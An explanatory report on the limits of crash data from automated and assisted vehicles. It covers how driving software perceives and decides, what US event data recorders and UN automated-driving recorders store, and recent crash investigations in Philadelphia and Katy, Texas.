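# Why crash data from automated and assisted vehicles often cannot show what the software perceived or decided

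## How driving software works and what an investigator needs to know

In automated and assisted vehicles, software does part or all of the driving. It uses cameras and other sensors to work out what is around the car, then steers, accelerates or brakes accordingly. When such a car crashes, an investigator has to establish how it moved, as in any crash, and also what the software had detected and why it acted as it did. Most cars have an event data recorder, usually in the airbag control module, that stores a few seconds of vehicle motion and driver inputs around a crash. An investigator can use this data to establish fairly well how the car moved, but can learn hardly anything from it about what the software detected or why it acted as it did.

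### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car both steers and controls its speed while a human supervises constantly. In its public chart, SAE International (2021) tells this person that "you must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety". According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, that person is still driving even with both feet off the pedals. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system does the whole driving task while it is on. That task includes avoiding crashes, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The person in a Level 3 car need not watch the road but must take over driving when the system requests it. Levels 4 and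 5 never require this. Level 4 works only under set conditions, while Level 5 works under all conditions.

A missed hazard means different things at different levels of automation. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, points out that SAE's standard describes Level 2 as having only a limited ability to detect and respond to objects and events. A Level 2 car that runs into a stopped vehicle may therefore have worked as its maker intended, and the failure may lie with the driver who was supposed to be watching. At Level 4 no human has that job, so no one is expected to catch a hazard the software misses.

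### One cycle of the software

Driving software runs as a loop. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses LAV, an open-source research system, as a worked example. LAV runs its main function 20 times a second, so a car at 70 mph travels about five feet between runs.

Each pass begins with sensor frames: a camera image, radar returns, and perhaps a cloud of distance points from a lidar (a laser scanner). A detector searches the frames for objects. It typically gives each one a box around it, a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score, and it discards anything that scores below a fixed threshold. A tracker links detections from successive frames, so that thirty separate boxes become one car with a position and a speed. The prediction stage estimates where each tracked object will go next. The planner then picks a trajectory, a short path with speeds attached, that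 follows the route and avoids the predicted positions of the tracked objects. Finally, the controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the loop starts again with new frames.

A modular system keeps these stages separate, and they pass messages to each other. As Feng and colleagues describe it, each module publishes its results under a named topic, and any other module can subscribe to that topic. An engineer who has saved the messages can read them in order to find where the error occurred. For example, the detector may have listed the truck, but the prediction stage wrongly predicted that it would pull away. Kapse (2026) observes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review of the two designs, that a detection module usually passes on only the box and the label. Information about the scene that the detector leaves out never reaches the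 planner or anyone reading the log.

An end-to-end network is a neural network trained to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control commands, and it need not produce readable intermediate results. One early design, cited in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), turns a camera image, some vehicle measurements and a high-level command into a driving action without producing a list of objects. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle group of systems in which engineers train perception, prediction and planning together but keep the intermediate results, which would help a crash investigator.

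### Four kinds of evidence

In a hypothetical crash, a car is travelling at 70 mph at night with Level 2 assistance switched on. It does not slow down before hitting a vehicle stopped in its lane.

An investigator can first look for the vehicle state, meaning speed, acceleration, pedal position, steering angle and similar physical quantities. In this case the car stayed at 70 mph, steered straight, and did not brake. These data establish what the car did, but they are equally consistent with a distracted driver in an ordinary car, a broken sensor, or software that mistook the stopped vehicle for part of a bridge.

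System status data show whether an assistance or automation feature was available, engaged, warning the driver or faulty. The NTSB wants the US road safety regulator to require new Level 2 cars to record roughly these items. Its page on *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* lists availability, engagement and refused activation, driver alerts, and system faults. The invented car's status record shows that the assistance was engaged, with no fault and no warning to the driver, so an investigator knows that the software was controlling the speed. But a working, engaged system would leave the same record whether or not it had detected the stopped vehicle.

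An investigator needs the system outputs to tell a perception error from a planning error. These are the data the software produced internally: detected objects, predicted paths, the chosen trajectory, and braking requests. Suppose the hypothetical car kept them. The object list contains no vehicle in the lane, the trajectory runs straight ahead at 70 mph, and there is no braking request. The planner worked correctly given that object list, so the investigator would examine perception next.

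What remains is the cause of the output. Why did the list contain no vehicle? A blocked camera could be responsible, or a fault in combining camera and radar. Even if the sensors delivered a clean image, a detector can miss an object in several ways, and Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, worked out what they are for two widely used designs. Such a detector first proposes regions of the image that might hold an object, then adjusts each box and scores it against the possible classes, and then deletes duplicates. They found five places where this can fail:

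- no proposed region covers the object;
- the adjustment step moves a good box off the object;
- the classifier gives the object the wrong label;
- the classifier scores the object as background;
- the clean-up step deletes the correct box because a badly placed one had a higher score.

On a standard set of photographs, one of the detectors, Faster R-CNN, missed 10,464 of 36,335 objects. Roughly 58% of the misses occurred because it scored the object as background, and 20% because it never proposed a region for the object. Both kinds of miss can look the same from outside, since neither produces a detection. The output can also suggest the wrong cause. Most misplaced boxes resulted from errors in the classifier rather than in the component that places boxes. The test images were everyday photographs and robot footage rather than traffic, and newer detectors have different internals, so the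 percentages do not apply to a car on the road. The finding that an output does not identify its own cause probably does apply, since it depends only on a detector having several steps, any of which can lose the object.

### What "perceived" and "decided" mean for software

Lawyers, journalists and engineers all ask whether the car "saw" the obstacle, but the word can mean at least three things. The obstacle may have produced a weak signal in the network by changing its activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally for one input). The software may have computed a detection but discarded it because its score was below the threshold. Or the detection may have cleared the threshold and gone on to the later stages as a confirmed object. Only a confirmed object could have affected a modular planner, so "perceived" is best used to mean that the perception stage passed the object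 to the planning stages.

The weaker conditions do occur in practice. Miller and colleagues found that when Faster R-CNN scored an object as background, its region-proposal step had reliably marked the spot as likely to contain something. Part of the network had responded to the object, but the output list was still empty. Two people could therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether the car saw the object.

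Real systems also assign detections different levels of confidence. In a March 2024 crash in Philadelphia that the NTSB investigated, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free Level 2 mode hit a stopped car at about 72 mph. One of its modules had logged a stationary vehicle ahead 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking on that model required a confidence of 5, so this detection could not trigger it.

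A plan to slow down, a request to brake and braking force at the wheels are separate events, and any of them can occur without the next. The term "decided to brake" is useful if it means that the planning or control software issued a request. Whether the brakes then acted is a question of vehicle state. A record may include a request without showing whether the car acted on it. The Philadelphia car's module logged a request for a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds but, by design, did not log whether the car carried it out, so the NTSB could not say whether the driver got the warning.

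A missing brake request is also ambiguous, because the software can detect an obstacle and still not brake. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control on that Ford model does not slow for stationary vehicles, even ones it has detected. Ford told investigators that it chose this rule because false detections at long range would cause sudden, unnecessary braking. If a car with such a rule hits a stopped vehicle, the cause may be the rule in its design document rather than a failure to detect the vehicle.

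It is sometimes hard to say where in the software a decision was made. In the LAV example from Feng and colleagues, a simulated car made an emergency stop in the middle of a roundabout. A neural network had returned a braking probability of about 0.2 in response to a red truck, which from that angle shared some features with a red traffic light. An ordinary line of code compared this low value with a fixed threshold of 0.1 and commanded full braking. With the threshold at 0.5, the car drove on. The recorded outputs support blaming either the network for the 0.2 or the programmer for the 0.1. An investigator can read the threshold in the code but has no comparable line to read for the 0.2, because it came from the network's training.

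### Two gaps in the evidence

An investigator may be unable to answer a question about the software for either of two reasons. The first is that the information was never kept. The invented car, for example, might have computed an object list, used it and overwritten it a moment later. The second is that the information was kept but nobody can interpret it. If the car stored every activation in its network, the investigator would have millions of numbers, none of them labelled "stopped vehicle".

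The Philadelphia crash is a simple example of information that was missing because it was not saved. The software tracked several objects around the car, but the module saved data on only the lead vehicle and only for the final two seconds. The NTSB therefore could not determine when a car ahead had swerved out of the lane and exposed the stopped one, which a longer recording would have shown.

The second gap remains even when a vehicle stores more data. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) states that networks that turn camera images directly into driving actions offer no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning. The claim may be overstated, because the paper promotes an alternative that adds language to the network, but the difficulty is real.

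The gaps also overlap, as work on missed detections shows. To identify which step lost an object, Miller and colleagues needed the candidate boxes and scores from inside the detector. For a single small image, one detector design produces 1,000 candidates and the other 163,206, while the final output is perhaps a few dozen objects. A manufacturer has little reason to save all this data from every frame. The method also requires the missed object's true location, which is easier to establish after a crash because investigators can use the wreckage. Even with everything saved, the method identifies only the component that failed. It can establish that the classifier scored a stopped car as background, but not why it did so for that car in that light.

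What investigators and regulators can do next depends partly on whether the data was never kept or was kept but can't be interpreted. For example, a regulator looking for a defect needs to know whether the fault affects one car or every car with the same software. A log showing "no vehicle reported" could result from a dirty lens on one car or from a classifier that confuses unlit vehicles with the road behind them, which may affect a whole fleet. If the data that would distinguish these causes was never kept, the regulator can ask for better recording and wait for the next crash. The NTSB says the lack of federal recording requirements has hindered both its own investigations and the regulator's oversight of possible defects in Level 2 systems. If the data exists but no one can interpret it, a recording rule will not help, and the regulator has to fall back on testing the software from outside.

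Assigning fault is similarly difficult. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem posed by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. An unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, and there are no witnesses, so only the vehicle's records can establish what happened. The paper adds that many parties contribute to perception, planning and control, so it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Readable outputs would at least show whether the stage that failed came from the sensor supplier, the software developer or the carmaker. If outputs are missing, a court can still ask who chose not to keep them. It is much less clear what a court should do with a complete record that no expert can interpret, because in that case no one has failed to keep evidence.

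Knowing the cause matters most for preventing a repeat, because a repair for the wrong cause may do very little. Miller and colleagues calculated that fixing every type of miss except the background error would cut Faster R-CNN's misses by 41% on the standard photographs. The same repairs would remove only 17.5% of misses on images from robots exploring underground, where the background error dominated.

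## What an event data recorder stores

Nearly every new car in the United States has an event data recorder (EDR). US rules do not require carmakers to fit one, but those that do must follow Part 563, a regulation of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule that lengthened the required recording, estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles of model year 2021 have a compliant EDR. Part 563 applies only to vehicles with a gross weight rating of up to 8,500 pounds and an unloaded weight of up to 5,500 pounds, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). One member of the public warned NHTSA that some heavy electric cars exceed the unloaded weight limit.

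### From buffer to permanent memory

The EDR is usually part of the airbag control module, which controls when the airbags fire and generates its own data about airbags and seat belts. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025), a proposal to delay the new requirements, explains that the module receives speed, pedal position and similar values from the car's other computers over an internal network. The EDR holds these values in a rolling buffer, where new values continually overwrite old ones, so on an ordinary drive each value lasts no more than a few seconds.

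When a crash reaches the trigger threshold, the EDR copies the buffer and its measurements of the crash itself into memory that keeps its contents without power. The copying needs electricity, but the collision may have cut off the battery, so the module carries capacitors as a reserve. The same reserve has to fire the airbags and, in an electric car, help shut off the high-voltage supply. Every record includes a yes or no value showing whether the EDR finished writing the file.

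The powertrain computer in a 2007 Ford could record more than 20 seconds of data before a crash, but Ford told NHTSA that the computer had no reserve power and did not meet Part 563's requirements for surviving a crash. Ford later moved the recording to the module that controls the airbags and belts, where it covered five seconds before a crash.

### Why a collision with a pedestrian may leave no record

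Part 563 sets the trigger at a change in speed of 8 km/h (about 5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Firing an airbag or any other restraint that cannot be reset also counts as a trigger.

A pedestrian usually has too little mass to slow a car by the 8 km/h needed to trigger a recording. Suppose a 1,800 kg car travelling at 64 km/h (40 mph) hits a 75 kg pedestrian and the two move on together. By conservation of momentum, their speed afterwards is 64 × 1,800 ÷ 1,875, or about 61.4 km/h. The car has lost 2.6 km/h, about a third of the trigger threshold. It would have to be travelling at 200 km/h to lose 8 km/h from the impact alone. Unless a restraint deploys, the EDR may overwrite the data from a fatal collision, just as it overwrites data from ordinary driving.

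In comments to NHTSA before the 2024 rule, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording. This would preserve data from many pedestrian collisions but miss those in which the software never detected the pedestrian and so never braked. NHTSA ruled the trigger outside the scope of its rulemaking and did not change it.

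### The data elements

Part 563 has one table of 15 elements that every EDR must store and a second table of mostly optional elements. A maker that saves an optional element for later download must follow the regulation's format.

| | Required in every EDR | Required only if the maker records it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Speed; engine throttle or accelerator pedal position; brake on or off | Engine rpm; steering input; anti-lock brake activity; stability control status |
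| Motion in the crash | Forward or backward change in speed, its maximum, and the time of the maximum | Sideways change in speed, its maximum and time; time of the maximum combined change; acceleration in three directions; roll angle |
| Restraints | Driver's belt; airbag warning lamp; firing time of both front airbags | Front passenger's belt and airbag switch; firing times of side airbags, curtain airbags and belt tighteners; whether a late airbag stage fired only to dispose of its propellant |
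| Occupants | None | Seat position; size and position of the people in front |
| The file | Ignition count at the crash and at download; number of impacts; time between the first two; whether the file is complete | None |

Cars whose front airbags inflate in several stages must also store the firing time of each later stage.

Neither column has an entry for a detected object, a planned path, a braking request or whether driver assistance was on. Manufacturers can add such items voluntarily, and NHTSA found that some 2021 vehicles store the status of adaptive cruise control, automatic emergency braking or forward collision warning. General Motors told the agency that its latest EDR has 46 pre-crash elements. An investigator may therefore find useful system status in one car and none in another, and both records can comply with Part 563.

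Some of the required elements are also less informative than they look. A manufacturer can store either the position of the accelerator pedal, which reflects what the driver did, or the opening of the engine throttle. In a car with an electronic throttle, the two do not always match, and cruise control can open the throttle with nobody touching the pedal. A record with only the throttle value may not show whether the driver or the software was accelerating. Similarly, SAE International's EDR committee pointed out to NHTSA that a brake reading of "on" can mean that the driver was resting a foot on the pedal or had tapped it to cancel cruise control.

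The EDR does not synchronize its pre-crash elements with each other, and a sample labelled as one second before impact may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact itself. At 72 mph, a car covers about 106 feet in a second. An investigator may not be able to tell from the record whether the driver braked before or after steering.

### Twenty seconds instead of five

For years, Part 563 required five seconds of pre-crash data at two samples per second (2 Hz). NHTSA's December 2024 rule raised this to 20 seconds at 10 Hz for the seven elements in the first row of the table, four of which remain optional.

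Congress had ordered the agency in 2015 to find out how much recording time investigators need. Researchers at Virginia Tech first found from existing EDR records that five seconds missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. They then examined studies that had continuously recorded ordinary people's driving, and concluded that 20 seconds would cover what drivers did before 90% of crashes, or 12.3 seconds if intersections were excluded.

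SAE's committee objected that the researchers had measured how long drivers' actions last rather than what causes crashes, and that most of the extra seconds would show a car driving steadily. NHTSA replied that driver error contributes to most crashes, so investigators need to see the driver's whole response.

The figures below compare the two requirements for a car travelling at a constant 72 mph. The record sizes are based on the 929 bytes that NHTSA gives for a typical crash record containing every element in both of the regulation's tables.

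| | 5 seconds at 2 Hz | 20 seconds at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per element | 11 | 201 |
| Samples for the three required elements | 33 | 603 |
| Samples for all seven elements | 77 | 1,407 |
| Distance covered by the record | 528 feet | 2,112 feet |
| Distance between samples | 53 feet | 10.6 feet |
| Approximate size of a record | 929 bytes | 2,259 bytes |

The higher sampling rate makes it easier to reconstruct what a driver did. At 2 Hz, a driver can press and release the brake between two samples without it being recorded, but most such inputs would appear at 10 Hz. The higher rate also helps investigators recognise when a driver pressed the accelerator by mistake. The longer recording period can show a car rolling through a stop sign well before the impact, if the investigator knows where the sign was.

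The rule requires longer recordings with more samples, but it adds no data on perception or automation. The recorder in the hypothetical car that hit a stopped vehicle at 70 mph would store 201 speed readings instead of 11, all of them 70 mph, and would show the brake off throughout. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB still could not have learned from the recorder when the car ahead swerved away, because Part 563 has no element for other vehicles. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, had asked for data on object detection and failing sensors, and the NTSB had told NHTSA that the existing elements were not enough for crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA agreed that additional elements might help but said they were outside the scope of this rule.

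An EDR holds very little data compared with a camera. A modest camera that takes 30 one-megapixel frames a second, at one byte per pixel, would produce 600 million bytes in 20 seconds before compression, about 265,000 times the size of the longer EDR record. Few investigators would need every raw frame, but even one would take up more than 400 times the space of that record, too much for an EDR with only the memory the new rule calls for.

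### The dispute over memory and capacitors

Carmakers and suppliers argued that the longer recording would be expensive. NHTSA had calculated that all seven elements would need 1,330 more bytes per crash, making a typical record 2.4 times as large. SAE's committee said that some suppliers expected to need 8.5 times as much memory. General Motors expected its record to grow 11.5 times, from about 720 bytes to 8,260, and said it needed space for three such records. Much of the gap between GM's and NHTSA's estimates arises because GM assumed that it would record all 46 of its pre-crash elements at the new rate to keep the software simple, whereas the rule requires this for seven at most.

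The objection about capacitors is harder to dismiss. More data takes longer to write, and the capacitor's reserve power has to last until the EDR has finished. NHTSA estimated that a larger capacitor would cost an extra two cents. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, replied in its petition against the rule that estimates of the capacitor size differed by a factor of about 1,000, and that changing the number of capacitors could affect the design of the onboard computers. MEMA, a suppliers' association, added that bigger capacitors can require a new circuit board, housing and mounting position, and perhaps new crash tests.

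NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the final rule of May 2026, delayed the original September 2027 deadline without changing what EDRs must eventually record. From September 2028, 25% of a maker's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply, and the share rises by 25 percentage points a year until all must comply from September 2031. Small-volume makers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033. For several years, new cars of the same age may therefore store very different lengths of data.

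Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a lobby group, opposed the delay. It argued that nearly all vehicles already have EDRs, that the update needs minimal software changes and a little more memory, and that full compliance would now come more than a decade after the deadline Congress set for the rule. A vehicle technology group from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also called the memory needs "relatively small" and the delay a "failure of regulatory duty". It wanted NHTSA to adopt IEEE's standard for a separate recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records whether a human or the machine was driving. NHTSA declined because its proposal had not covered automated driving data.

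Critics of the delay have the better case on memory, since the rule requires only a few kilobytes. But NHTSA accepted that some cars may need larger capacitors and other new hardware, and it gave weight to EDRs being voluntary. The Alliance had warned that makers unable to redesign an EDR in time might switch it off. The agency said in 2024 that it did not share that concern, but in 2026 it cited the same risk as a reason for the delay, because a car with its EDR switched off would give investigators no data.

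### The European rules

UN Regulation 160, an international standard for EDRs, has 23 mandatory pre-crash elements, compared with three in the United States under Part 563. A revised version that took effect in July 2024 added elements for modern safety technologies. Europe also makes the EDR itself compulsory, which Part 563 does not. According to NHTSA, new types of passenger cars and light commercial vehicles there have needed one since July 2022, and all new vehicles of these kinds since July 2024. Several commenters urged NHTSA to follow the European Union in recording data on driver assistance.

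The European recording is shorter, however. SAE's committee listed the EU regulation, which follows Regulation 160, among those requiring at least five seconds at 2 Hz, and NHTSA gives the same minimum for Regulation 160 itself. The NTSB has described the EU rule as covering 30 seconds of safety-system status. That figure is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum and should be checked against the regulation's text before anyone relies on it.

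Once the US phase-in is complete, American records will therefore cover a longer period than European ones but contain fewer kinds of data. European records will probably be more useful for finding out whether an assistance feature was active.

### What the data settled in a Texas crash

Vehicle state data can settle a dispute about what a driver did. In 2010, NHTSA used EDR data from Toyotas to investigate claims that the cars had accelerated on their own. After a fatal Tesla crash in Texas, the NTSB used EDR data and an examination of the steering wheel to establish that the driver's and passenger's seats were both occupied, and that the car had reached 67 mph in the five seconds before the crash.

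On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a person inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 feature, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Data from the car indicated that he then overrode the feature by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The speed limit was 30 mph.

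Press accounts differ from the NTSB's report and from each other. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had been using Autopilot, another Tesla feature. It also presents the NTSB as having found that he caused the crash, although the agency has not yet determined a probable cause. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that the acceleration "disabled" the system. The NTSB wrote only that the driver "manually overrode" it, which does not necessarily mean the system switched off.

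The difference matters because pressing the accelerator may override only part of the system. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* quotes an investigator who wrote in the criminal complaint that pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed while the software continues to steer. No court has tested the complaint's allegations, but it describes the data in more detail than the NTSB does. Investigators downloaded data from the airbag module and obtained camera footage and data on steering, braking and acceleration. They concluded that the driver had held the accelerator fully down for about six seconds and had not braked in the final minute. A minute is far longer than either version of Part 563 requires, so some of this evidence probably came from other parts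 of the car.

The data show that the pedal was fully down, which explains the acceleration whatever the software had detected. A pedal reading alone cannot distinguish a foot from a jammed pedal, but according to the complaint, an inspection found no stuck pedal and no interference from the floor mat. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) said the findings suggested that the software was not to blame, which is reasonable as far as the speed is concerned.

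It is less clear who was steering. According to the complaint, the software had signalled and begun a left turn, and the wheel then straightened as the driver pressed harder on the accelerator. Prosecutors say his override sent the car straight on. But if the software was still steering, it may have abandoned the turn because the car was going too fast. Or the driver may have turned the wheel himself. A record of the wheel's angle would look the same in both cases.

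The NTSB's preliminary report also does not state whether the perception stage had registered the end of the street or the house, or whether the planner had chosen a path that avoided them. The software may have requested braking that the accelerator pedal overrode, or it may have requested no braking. Speed, pedal and steering data cannot show which of these possibilities occurred.

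## What recorders designed for automated driving add

Prosecutors in the Katy case had to infer from pedal and steering data how much of the driving the software was still doing. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), a recorder for vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, logs this kind of information directly. Its first purpose is to show whether the human or the system was driving. Rules that governments approved at the United Nations in June 2026 will add camera images and other data from the seconds around a crash.

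### A log of who was driving

UN Regulation 157 introduced the DSSAD for automated lane keeping systems, Level 3 systems that drive on motorways. The recorder makes an entry whenever one of a set list of events occurs. The most important are:

- someone activates or deactivates the system;
- the system asks the driver to take over;
- the driver overrides the system with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator;
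- the system begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, typically slowing to a stop because the driver has not responded.

Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a reason. For example, the reason for a takeover request can be a planned motorway exit, an unexpected event, a missing driver or a system failure, each with its own code.

Suppose a log shows activation at 08:14:02, a takeover request at 08:31:40, a steering override at 08:31:46 and a collision at 08:31:47. The system drove for more than 17 minutes, requested a takeover, and kept driving for about six more seconds until the driver took the wheel. It is less clear how long the driver then had to react. If the clock drops fractions of a second, the override could have come anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds before the collision. At 70 mph a car travels about 200 feet in two seconds, so the difference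 could determine whether the driver had any chance of avoiding the crash.

The UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) agreed that a DSSAD is primarily for monitoring safety performance and identifying when the system was in control, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Others could also use the data to establish liability. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, gives liability more weight. TRL writes that if the record confirms that the system was in control at the time of an incident, the legally liable party in Britain would be the "Authorised Self-Driving Entity", the company answerable for how the vehicle drives itself, and not the person on board. The log can support that conclusion without containing anything about how well the system drove.

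One event in Regulation 157, the system abandoning a lane change, comes closer to a planning decision. The regulation distinguishes the lane change procedure, which starts when the car begins to indicate, from the manoeuvre, which starts when a front wheel crosses the lane marking. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the officials responsible for the recording rules discussed logging an abandoned manoeuvre instead of an abandoned procedure. Under that wording, a car that indicated, detected a motorcycle alongside and stayed in its lane would not log the abandoned lane change.

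### The status of the 2026 rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, approved two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation that GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 26. Both require vehicles to record and store safety-relevant data. Neither covers driver assistance (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*), so they would not have applied to the Level 2 cars in Philadelphia and Katy.

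Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) still described it as a draft in a formal notice issued on 30 July. It will be considered adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals (at least 13) object within six months of the notice. That is unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. UN News (2026) reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in roughly one month, which is inconsistent with the six-month objection period.

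Once in force, Regulation 185 will bind the parties to the 1958 agreement, except any that object or give notice that they will not apply it from the start date. Those parties recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer with approval in one country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. The regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

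The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement. They were among 13 countries that voted for the global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, which has much weaker legal force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and that a country that decides it cannot do so explains why in writing. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says Canada's transport ministry would have to write the rules into national safety standards before anyone could enforce them. The June vote therefore does not oblige any manufacturer to fit a DSSAD to a car sold in the United States.

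### What the new rules require a vehicle to record

In June 2025 the World Forum endorsed a voluntary guidance document on DSSAD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). By May 2026 officials had moved the guidance into annexes of the new rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers will have to follow the annex to get a vehicle approved under Regulation 185.

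A DSSAD under these provisions keeps two kinds of record. It logs time-stamped events throughout the drive, much as under Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* gives three examples:

- activation and deactivation of an automated driving feature;
- the vehicle leaving its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed the feature to work;
- fallback responses, in which the system reacts to a failure or to leaving those conditions, for example by stopping.

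When an event such as a collision triggers the recorder, it also saves time-series data (repeated measurements over a period), including vehicle dynamics and sensor information.

The most important addition is visual images. A draft circulated in March 2026 left open whether manufacturers had to record them. In April the working group agreed to make recording mandatory, from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In May GRVA adopted amendments that inserted "Mandatory" in the annex and removed the brackets around the unsettled paragraphs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) confirms that the final version, on which the World Forum voted in June, incorporated GRVA's changes, so the approved text requires manufacturers to record images.

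Seven seconds of images before the trigger is long enough for many crashes. A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 720 feet in that time, and it needs about 230 feet to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Its last chance to avoid a stationary vehicle by braking therefore comes a little over two seconds before impact. The images would cover that moment and several seconds before it. The 7 seconds after the trigger can show whether the vehicle stopped or drove on, which matters if it has hit someone lying in front of it or underneath it.

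The new provisions also cover detected objects. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed text on them in February 2026, and the UN working group on recorders approved definitions the same month. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) records the approval but not the wording. If "detected" means that the software confirmed an object and passed it to the planner, the record will leave out weak detections like the Ford's in Philadelphia. If it means every candidate the detector considered, the record could run to thousands of boxes per frame. And if the definition depends on the manufacturer's own threshold, two cars with the same sensors could record different objects in the same scene and both comply.

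The table below sorts the recorded items into the four kinds of evidence.

| Item | Where it appears | Kind of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation and deactivation | Regulation 157; 2026 rules | System status | Whether the system was driving |
| Takeover request | Regulation 157 | System status | When the system asked for help, and the coded reason |
| Driver override | Regulation 157 | System status, plus a driver input | When and how the driver intervened |
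| Minimum-risk manoeuvre or other fallback | Regulation 157; 2026 rules | System status | When the system stopped driving normally |
| Leaving the operational design domain | 2026 rules | System status | Whether conditions exceeded the design limits |
| Vehicle dynamics | 2026 rules | Vehicle state | How the vehicle moved |
| Detected objects | 2026 rules | System outputs | What the perception stage reported |
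| Sensor information | 2026 rules | System status if it is a fault code; an input if it is a measurement | Whether a sensor was working, or what it measured |
| Visual images | 2026 rules | An input, so none of the four | What was visible to the camera |

The items that GlobalAutoRegs describes do not include a planned path or a braking request. If a record shows that a vehicle detected a pedestrian but did not slow, an investigator without those outputs could not tell whether the planner never requested braking or the brakes failed to carry out a request.

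### Whether any field reaches the cause

Suppose the hypothetical car that hit a stopped vehicle at night had been a Level 3 car with a recorder that met the 2026 rules. The event log shows that the system was active, had not left its operational design domain and had not begun a fallback response, so the software was responsible for watching the road. The images show the stopped vehicle, unlit but visible, for the last four seconds before the crash. The list of detected objects contains nothing in the lane.

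This is far more than an EDR would provide. The investigator knows that the planner had no object to avoid and that at least one camera had a usable view. If the recorded image came from the camera that the detector used, a blocked lens is not a plausible explanation. But the detector could still have lost the vehicle in any of the five ways that Miller and colleagues identified, because the images and the empty list would look the same in each case.

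Reason codes come closest to recording a cause, but they record why control changed. From a takeover request with the code for a system failure, an investigator can learn why the system asked the driver to take over, but may still not know what caused the failure. In the hypothetical crash, the system would have recorded no code, because the software detected no problem.

TRL describes the time-series data as a way to answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS (automated driving system) respond?" A regulator can then compare the response with what a safe system should have done. The data can show that a system performed badly, which may be enough to order a recall or assign liability, but no required field records why the network classified a visible vehicle as background.

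Recording detected objects is also difficult in a vehicle driven by an end-to-end network, which may never produce an object list. The manufacturer could add a separate detector to fill the field. The recorder would then store what that detector found, but the driving network might have responded to something else in the image.

### Other recording standards

Several other bodies have written standards for the same kind of recorder, but a standard does not guarantee that a car's record will include perceived objects or planned paths.

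SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) is a voluntary recommended practice. It sets a minimum list of data elements and a common record format for events that reach a trigger threshold. SAE reasons that, with no human driver, the automated system "could be the only witness of a collision event". The data are therefore meant to help investigators analyse how the system performed, as well as identify who was driving. The common format would also save investigators from learning a different file layout for each manufacturer.

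IEEE 1616.1, the standard for data storage systems for automated driving (DSSAD), is also voluntary, and NHTSA declined to adopt it in its EDR rule. The standard is meant to show who was driving, and a recorder can do that without storing the objects the software detected or the paths it planned.

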